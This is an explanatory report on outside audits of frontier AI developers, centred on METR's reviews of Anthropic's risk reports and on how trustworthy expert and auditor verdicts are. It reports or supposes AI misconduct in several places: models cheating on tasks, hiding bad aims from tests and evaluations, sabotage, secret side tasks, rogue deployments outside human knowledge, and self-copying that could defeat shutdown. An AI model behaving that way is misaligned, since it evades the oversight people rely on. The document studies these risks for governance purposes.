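The scope lists the models, the period, the risks and the claims the reviewers will examine. Readers can easily mistake a narrow review for a broad one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its verdict would be of little use to a regulator concerned with the biology filter.

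*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. In an adequacy review, they judge whether the policy and its implementation are enough to control the risk.

If the developer adopted the one-page test plan described earlier for the biology filter, compliance reviewers would check that the filter ran in every product and that the developer recruited 100 testers and finished on time. Adequacy reviewers would ask whether a novice with 40 hours is a fair stand-in for a determined attacker, and whether stopping 95 of 100 testers is good enough.

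Following a safety policy does not guarantee that a model is safe, and a developer can breach its policy without causing harm. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it once finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline and judged that the delay posed minimal risk.

Safety policies are often too vague for a reviewer to check directly, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release might include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. If one in ten of a developer's several hundred controls does not work, a reviewer who tests 10 has about one chance in three of finding no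 fault. Testing 30 reduces that chance to about 4%.

The type of evidence matters as much as the amount. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to provide, but they show only how a company intends to govern itself. Reviewers need system logs, interviews with ordinary staff and their own tests to learn what the company does in practice. Staff may hold back in interviews if they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in the release.

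Few firms have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four big accounting firms high on compliance work but low on AI expertise, and specialist testers such as METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance work. They suggest pairing an accounting firm with a specialist tester. For the biology filter, the team would also need biologists.

### Four levels of assurance

The regulator also has to decide how much certainty it needs from the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

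| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of the model with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
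| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; unredacted safety cases; interviews; incident records | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
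| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

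A level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is, so a developer could receive a favourable verdict at AAL-1 and a damning one at AAL-3. Verdicts at every level also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on and withdraw it when those conditions change.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, but by those figures an AAL-2 audit would cost at least half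 as much as running the $2 million biology filter for a year, so the regulator would probably want it to cover more than one safeguard.

### Obtaining the evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what a review at roughly the lower two levels involves. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very low sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe.

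In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, a critique by an internal team, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Another concerned whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.

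Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because a model penalised in training for writing about misconduct may stop writing about it but continue the misconduct. If monitors then found fewer problems in the chain of thought, that would not show that the model had improved.

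METR tried to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five relevant employees knew of an inaccuracy and was willing to mention it, a single interview would have an 80% chance of missing it. METR also asked whether any employee had reported a breach of the safety policy related to sabotage, and Anthropic said that none had. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

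METR also used its unredacted access to assess how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were valid, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any disagreement. METR found the redactions reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden evidence about the differences between its models, because METR's verdict partly depended on that evidence. Anthropic then added a summary.

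### Testing each claim

A single verdict on a long report would not show which parts are weak, so METR divided Anthropic's argument into its main conclusions, nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and three general claims about the model. For each part, METR considered whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

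METR also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably affect it. METR rates the reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the conclusion, so it can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it.

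Some objections were about relevance. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that this was barely evidence of that. A more serious objection concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that hiding a bad aim might be simple, and that the model could have learned to do it in training without ever writing the aim down. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training data of future models. Existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions.

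METR rated none of these issues critical and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It relied partly on its experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities.

The regulator could divide the argument for the biology filter in the same way. The developer might claim that the filter checks every exchange, that it blocks 95% of dangerous ones, and that few attackers keep trying for more than 40 hours. The developer could have thousands of tests to support the block rate but only a guess about how long attackers persist.

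### Exchanging drafts and publishing

Exchanging drafts lets reviewers correct their own mistakes and lets the developer supply missing evidence. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues by then, though some of the issues in the published version were new.

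Revising a report during review improves it but makes the developer's original work look better than it was. The developer can also remove an issue by deleting a sentence rather than strengthening the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, addresses this by having two versions. One assesses the report as METR received it on 11 February, and the other assesses Anthropic's revision of 3 March, which led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR recommends that readers use the review of the original.

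Developers can disclose anything from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report of the result with planned fixes. A bare statement would hardly help the regulator, who would not know what the reviewers examined or concluded. A useful verdict includes the version of the model and the report, the dates, the material the reviewers saw and the claims they could not verify.

A developer may also control what reviewers publish. Anthropic checked METR's pilot review for confidential information and changed nothing. It had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR disclosed this right and hopes to remove it in future. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's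 training.

### Agreement with doubts

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misconduct was "very low but not negligible". But METR had greater doubts than in 2025. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests, and METR said it was "uncertain" about this claim.

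METR's doubts came mainly from evaluation awareness. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise. Without a close study of how often Opus 4.6 recognised them and how this changed its behaviour, good results were weak evidence of good aims. Cheating added to METR's doubts. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

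Anthropic's private answers influenced METR's verdict in less obvious ways. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

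In 2025, Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusion would carry over to later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. METR also noticed that the 2026 report left this condition out, although another developer with weaker safeguards could give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Testing the model would not reveal such a gap, but an expert can find it by reading the argument.

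Even so, METR's confidence depended partly on outcomes, namely weeks of public use without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. A few weeks without a catastrophe add little evidence, as the earlier calculation showed. The absence of surprising abilities is probably better evidence, because many users try to get the most out of a new model and tend to publicise what they find. Neither observation is strong evidence about a model that conceals its misconduct.

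### A survey of sixteen people

METR's May 2026 review was more critical of Anthropic's reasoning. The company had argued that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked the necessary abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

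METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.
- Five people had first given a higher answer. Three thought it likely that the model would meet the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers but did not do the same with the others, which could have biased the result towards low risk.
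- The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its introduction described it as a main input to a decision on a safety threshold, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. The difference is small, but the survey was the main evidence for the conclusion.

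METR had missed the error two months earlier. In its March review, it criticised the same survey but wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. For the May review, METR received the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and Anthropic told it about the missing answer. To find the error, the reviewers needed more detailed evidence and a developer willing to disclose unflattering information.

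Other objections concerned the argument itself. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields without fully justifying this. It had also considered only full automation, although AI progress could still accelerate dramatically if people chose the direction while models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that METR had found the company's evidence inadequate.

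Reviewers would not have had those months of public use to draw on if the regulator had asked for a verdict before release, and they would not have them for a model that a company uses only internally. METR's conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

### When the assessor builds the case

In all three reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. Anthropic therefore chose the risks, the order of the claims and most of the evidence. A reviewer can point out gaps but may spend most of its time on what the developer chose to discuss.

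For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR built its own case about AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their full written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR also used its own tests, public documents and the results of an exercise in which one of its staff had probed Anthropic's defences from inside the company.

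METR asked whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could carry out.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

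This is compatible with METR's verdict on Opus 4.6, because a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. But it gives the regulator different information, because Anthropic's report was about whether one model's misconduct was likely to contribute to a catastrophe, while METR examined what was already possible inside several companies, including with unreleased models.

The companies could not veto the industry report, but they could redact private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. If companies with worse problems were more likely to withdraw, the published results would make the industry look safer than it was. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the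 process. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

### When Anthropic requires outside review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety policy for frontier models, commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Most of these do not need an outside review. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic must obtain one when a report meets two conditions:

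1. **It covers a "highly capable" model.** This means one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, which involves roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research centre's analysis of the February 2026 version, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.
2. **It is "significantly redacted".** The public version must leave out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right.

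Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (another governing body) can decide that the redactions are significant. A report on a highly capable model would therefore not automatically need an outside review if the public version were detailed enough. Outside readers could then examine the evidence, but none would be required to.

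Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and the company's choice of reviewer needs the Trust's approval. Reviews the Trust requests may be private. The policy sets rules on reviewers' expertise and financial interests, and lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Reviewers must comment on the information, the reasoning, their disagreements, the redactions and ways to reduce risk, much as METR did in its earlier reviews.

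The timing limits what a review can change. Anthropic's chief executive and policy officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that point, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their criticism may arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

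The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not use its power to request a review of the August 2026 risk report, and recommends that the Trust do so next time at the latest. An outsider may still have reviewed the August report, because Anthropic can arrange a review without a request, as it appears to have done for Opus 4.6.

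## How far expert verdicts can be trusted

Independent reviewers can still be wrong. Suppose five biologists with no ties to the developer examine the biology filter and call it adequate. The regulator would want to know whether five other biologists would have agreed, and whether filters that experts call adequate stop attackers from getting dangerous help.

Expert judgement is reliable if different experts give the same case the same verdict, and valid if their verdicts match outcomes. It can be reliable without being valid. For example, if all the experts favour long safety cases, they will agree with one another, but a long document doesn't make a filter any stronger. If two panels disagree about whether a filter meets the same standard, at least one of them is wrong.

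The percentage of cases on which experts agree can make them look more reliable than they are. The clinicians who marked ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Suppose two clinicians each approve 80% of responses at random. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

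Kappa is 0 when experts agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In this example, 74% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.19.

### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice tested how reliable their reviewers are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the chairs of the 2014 conference sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random but divided the senior members by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees reached opposite acceptance decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers.

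Later organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Since each committee accepted about 23%, roughly half the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Committees that accepted 23% at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa was about 0.35.

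Some of these disagreements were close calls, and the figure falls to 16% if borderline decisions count as agreement. The committees agreed much less on the best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for the conference's top two categories and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected from random choice.

Seven years after the 2014 experiment, accepted papers with higher review scores had not attracted more citations than those with lower scores. Higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* concludes that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, though citations are a crude measure of quality.

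If reviewers of AI safety cases are like NeurIPS reviewers, the regulator can rely on a panel to catch a poor safety case but not to choose between two good ones. They may do better, because they can spend weeks on a case and question the developer. The regulator could test this by giving the same safety case to two teams that don't communicate and comparing their verdicts. Duplicating every audit would be expensive, but a sample might be enough, since the NeurIPS organisers needed to duplicate only a tenth of their reviews.

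### Accredited hospitals

The validity of expert verdicts is easier to check in hospitals, where researchers can count deaths. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, requires hospitals to pass a review. About three-quarters pay a private organisation, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them, and state inspectors review the rest.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors had reviewed. It used records of more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. The comparison adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses, and between hospitals, such as size and location.

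| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. The difference in medical deaths, one fewer per 250 patients (95% range 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points), may still be real. It missed the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues set because they were testing four main outcomes.

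The weak results may reflect what inspectors look at. Lam and colleagues write that inspectors concentrate on structure and processes and pay less attention to whether a hospital achieves good outcomes. A compliance review of an AI developer is a similar kind of inspection.

The study had no group of hospitals without any review, so it does not show that inspection is useless. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that state inspection and private accreditation may have become similar in method and effect. Both could be preventing many deaths, or neither could be. In a column for surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. The objection is fair if the accreditor names those outcomes in advance.

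*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, lists 15 studies that found a positive effect on patients' outcomes and five that found none. In some of these studies, hospitals that complied closely with the standards had lower death rates, but that could also be because well-run hospitals find it easier to comply.

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* covers 962 public hospitals, 542 of them accredited by 2017. The death rate at the accredited hospitals was about an eighth lower after accreditation than before, yet the study concluded that accreditation had not improved the quality of care. An evaluator who only compared the accredited hospitals before and after accreditation would probably have called the programme a success.

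### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant and reports its findings to the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer considers the grade when setting premiums. The operators have good reason to be frank with one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

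Between 1980 and 2000, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one, and average output rose from less than 60% of what the reactors could have produced to almost 90%. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's progress.

But the creation of INPO was only one of many changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants, and operators trained their staff on better simulators. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets increased the rewards for running a plant without interruption. Some poor performers closed, which raised the industry's average without making any other plant safer. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no comparison group. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't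 check whether badly graded plants went on to have more incidents.

Peer review also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years, while both INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were inspecting the plant.

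If AI developers set up a similar scheme, the regulator could require them to archive every grade. Researchers could then compare the grades with later incidents, even if the public never saw the grades.

### Panels that grade AI developers

Panels that grade AI developers mostly judge documents rather than results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

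Two researchers did the initial scoring, each taking different criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. It published its reasons for all 780, so readers can dispute any score. But its description of the method doesn't include how often the researchers disagreed at first. A reviewer who has seen a colleague's score may also be reluctant to disagree with it.

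Small differences in these scores, such as Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, mean little. The scale for each criterion has no step between 25% and 50%, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about which applies. If all the criteria counted equally, raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would add more than one percentage point to its total and erase the gap. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large for a few such changes to erase.

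Other panels have ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they scored only written policies while the other panels also considered such things as safety research. Panels can disagree without being unreliable if they are answering different questions. A good policy also doesn't guarantee good conduct. For example, xAI promised in its policy to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits).

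The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, covers more than companies' policies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came top with 2.66 (C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and Mistral came last with 0.33 (F).

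The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. An average of 2.0 could come from seven Cs, or from three As, a C and three Fs. Each expert also decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain. A company's lower grade in one domain may therefore partly reflect who graded that domain.

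One disagreement that became public was over how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. Both groups had the same facts but interpreted the lack of evidence differently. A written rule for how to treat missing evidence would have prevented much of this.

One domain of the index, current harms, deals mainly with outcomes. It includes safety benchmarks and publicly reported incidents, but the institute acknowledges that these probably understate the real harm. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

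Checking whether the overall grades predict incidents would be difficult. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to be at least 0.67 to reach the usual level of statistical significance. The companies with the most users would probably also have the most incidents, however good their safety work.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures in general. Incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release had the most support. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in each of four areas of risk. These percentages measure what the experts thought of each type of measure in 2024, not whether they would agree about one developer's audit or whether any audit has prevented harm.

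### Making verdicts more consistent

The simplest way to make verdicts more reliable is to use more reviewers. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, about half the variation in review scores was subjective. This means that two reviewers' scores for the same papers would have a correlation *r* of about 0.5. If two panels each have *k* reviewers and average their scores, the correlation between the panels is

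k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.75 for panels of three and about 0.88 for panels of seven. The formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all seven rely on the same misleading summary from the developer, averaging their scores will not remove the error.

A written rubric helps by getting reviewers to answer the same question. Biologists asked "Is the filter adequate?" must each decide what adequate means. There is much less room for interpretation in "Did any tester obtain every step of the protocol within 40 hours?" But reviewers using a rubric can also agree about something unimportant. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor without the necessary expertise.

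Reviewers should score the case separately before they discuss it. If they talk first, they may agree only because the others deferred to the most confident reviewer. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because one reviewer may have noticed something the rest missed. Keeping the original scores lets the regulator calculate kappa and see which claims divided the panel.

Each reviewer should also state a level of confidence. Otherwise, a reviewer who is 55% sure that a filter is adequate may write the same verdict as one who is 95% sure. The regulator can check this confidence on questions that will soon be answered, such as whether a red team will defeat the filter within 40 hours. If reviewers are right only 60% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure, the regulator should discount their confidence about rare catastrophes too.

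The regulator could test the validity of expert verdicts more directly by inserting known mistakes into a copy of a safety case, with the developer's agreement, and counting how many the reviewers find. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding a given mistake, and they work independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three reviewers will find it. A panel that misses most of the planted mistakes has probably missed real ones too.

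### Judging a mechanism that nobody has used

Expert review, unlike counting outcomes, can assess a safety measure before anyone has needed it. Suppose a developer has an emergency procedure for shutting down a model that starts copying itself to other computers. This has never happened, so the procedure has no recorded failures, whether or not it works. An engineer who reads the design might notice that the shutdown command passes through a server the model has permission to change, so the procedure could fail the first time anyone needs it.

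Someone else can check the engineer's claim by looking up the server's permissions or running a drill, so the regulator doesn't have to take the engineer's word for it. Once the fault is confirmed, it doesn't matter how many other experts missed it. The low agreement between conference reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how far the regulator can trust a specific, checkable finding.

A verdict that the procedure would work deserves less trust, because it depends on whether the reviewer has thought of every important way the procedure could fail. Experts can be right about a mechanism and still reach the wrong conclusion. Doctors used to give some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a randomised trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died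 more often than those taking a placebo.

The regulator will therefore learn more by asking experts how the shutdown procedure could fail than by asking them to grade it. The developer can then test each suggested failure in a drill.

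## Keeping reviewers independent of the developer

A developer can influence a reviewer without offering a bribe or asking for a favourable verdict. Suppose the regulator relies on five biologists to judge the biology filter. Their judgement could shift towards the developer's interests in at least five ways:

- The developer pays them and may hire them again.
- The developer controls their access to the model, its records and its staff, and may not let a harsh critic back in.
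- They used to work for the developer or hope to work for it later.
- They rely on information that the developer selects.
- They share the developer's outlook, for example the belief that the model will do far more good than harm, so its arguments seem natural to them.

A remedy for one of these often does nothing for the others. A biologist who works without pay still needs a login.

Payment can influence a reviewer even when the fee does not depend on the verdict. Suppose a developer buys a $1 million audit every year, and a critical verdict makes the developer 25 percentage points more likely to use another auditor for the next four years. That verdict would cost the auditor an expected $1 million in future fees, about as much as this year's fee.

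### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

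1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

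Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

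Independent teams measured emissions at the end of the experiment and found that factories under the new system had cut them by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mainly because the worst polluters improved. The cut was modest, but few studies of auditing measure the harm that audits are meant to prevent at all. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a badly polluting factory, so its managers had reason to fear an honest report.

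The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. An evaluator who adopts only central payment cannot assume it will have the same effect.

A safety case is also harder to check than a chimney, where two competent people should get similar readings. Two competent panels may disagree about whether a filter is adequate. The regulator could still back-check the measurements in a review. If the reviewers ran 1,000 test requests through the biology filter, another team could repeat 200 of them and compare the results. A judgement about how long a real attacker would persist would be harder to repeat.

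A larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), examined payment and familiarity separately, using almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at companies that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when a member of the team had audited the same factory before. Auditors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of this. A returning auditor may also find fewer violations because the factory has corrected those found on the previous visit.

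### The Nimrod's independent adviser

A reviewer can fail even when the company under review did not choose or pay it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the aircraft's safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. The team's independent adviser was another company, QinetiQ. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry accepted the work, and later approved the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have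 revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The project team that employed QinetiQ as its adviser wanted the safety case finished and did not welcome difficult questions. QinetiQ also shared an assumption with the people it was meant to check, that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems therefore did not need to put pressure on QinetiQ.

An AI regulator could create the same problem. If a ministry has already announced that hospitals will use the biology model, and its own staff hire the reviewers, the reviewers may feel that they should not delay the model's use. Paying them from public funds would make them independent of the developer but not of the ministry. To guard against what happened with the Nimrod, the regulator could require reviewers to list the documents they read and the questions they asked, and check a sample of that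 list.

### Anthropic's three tiers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three-tier system that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

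| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions that fall into narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

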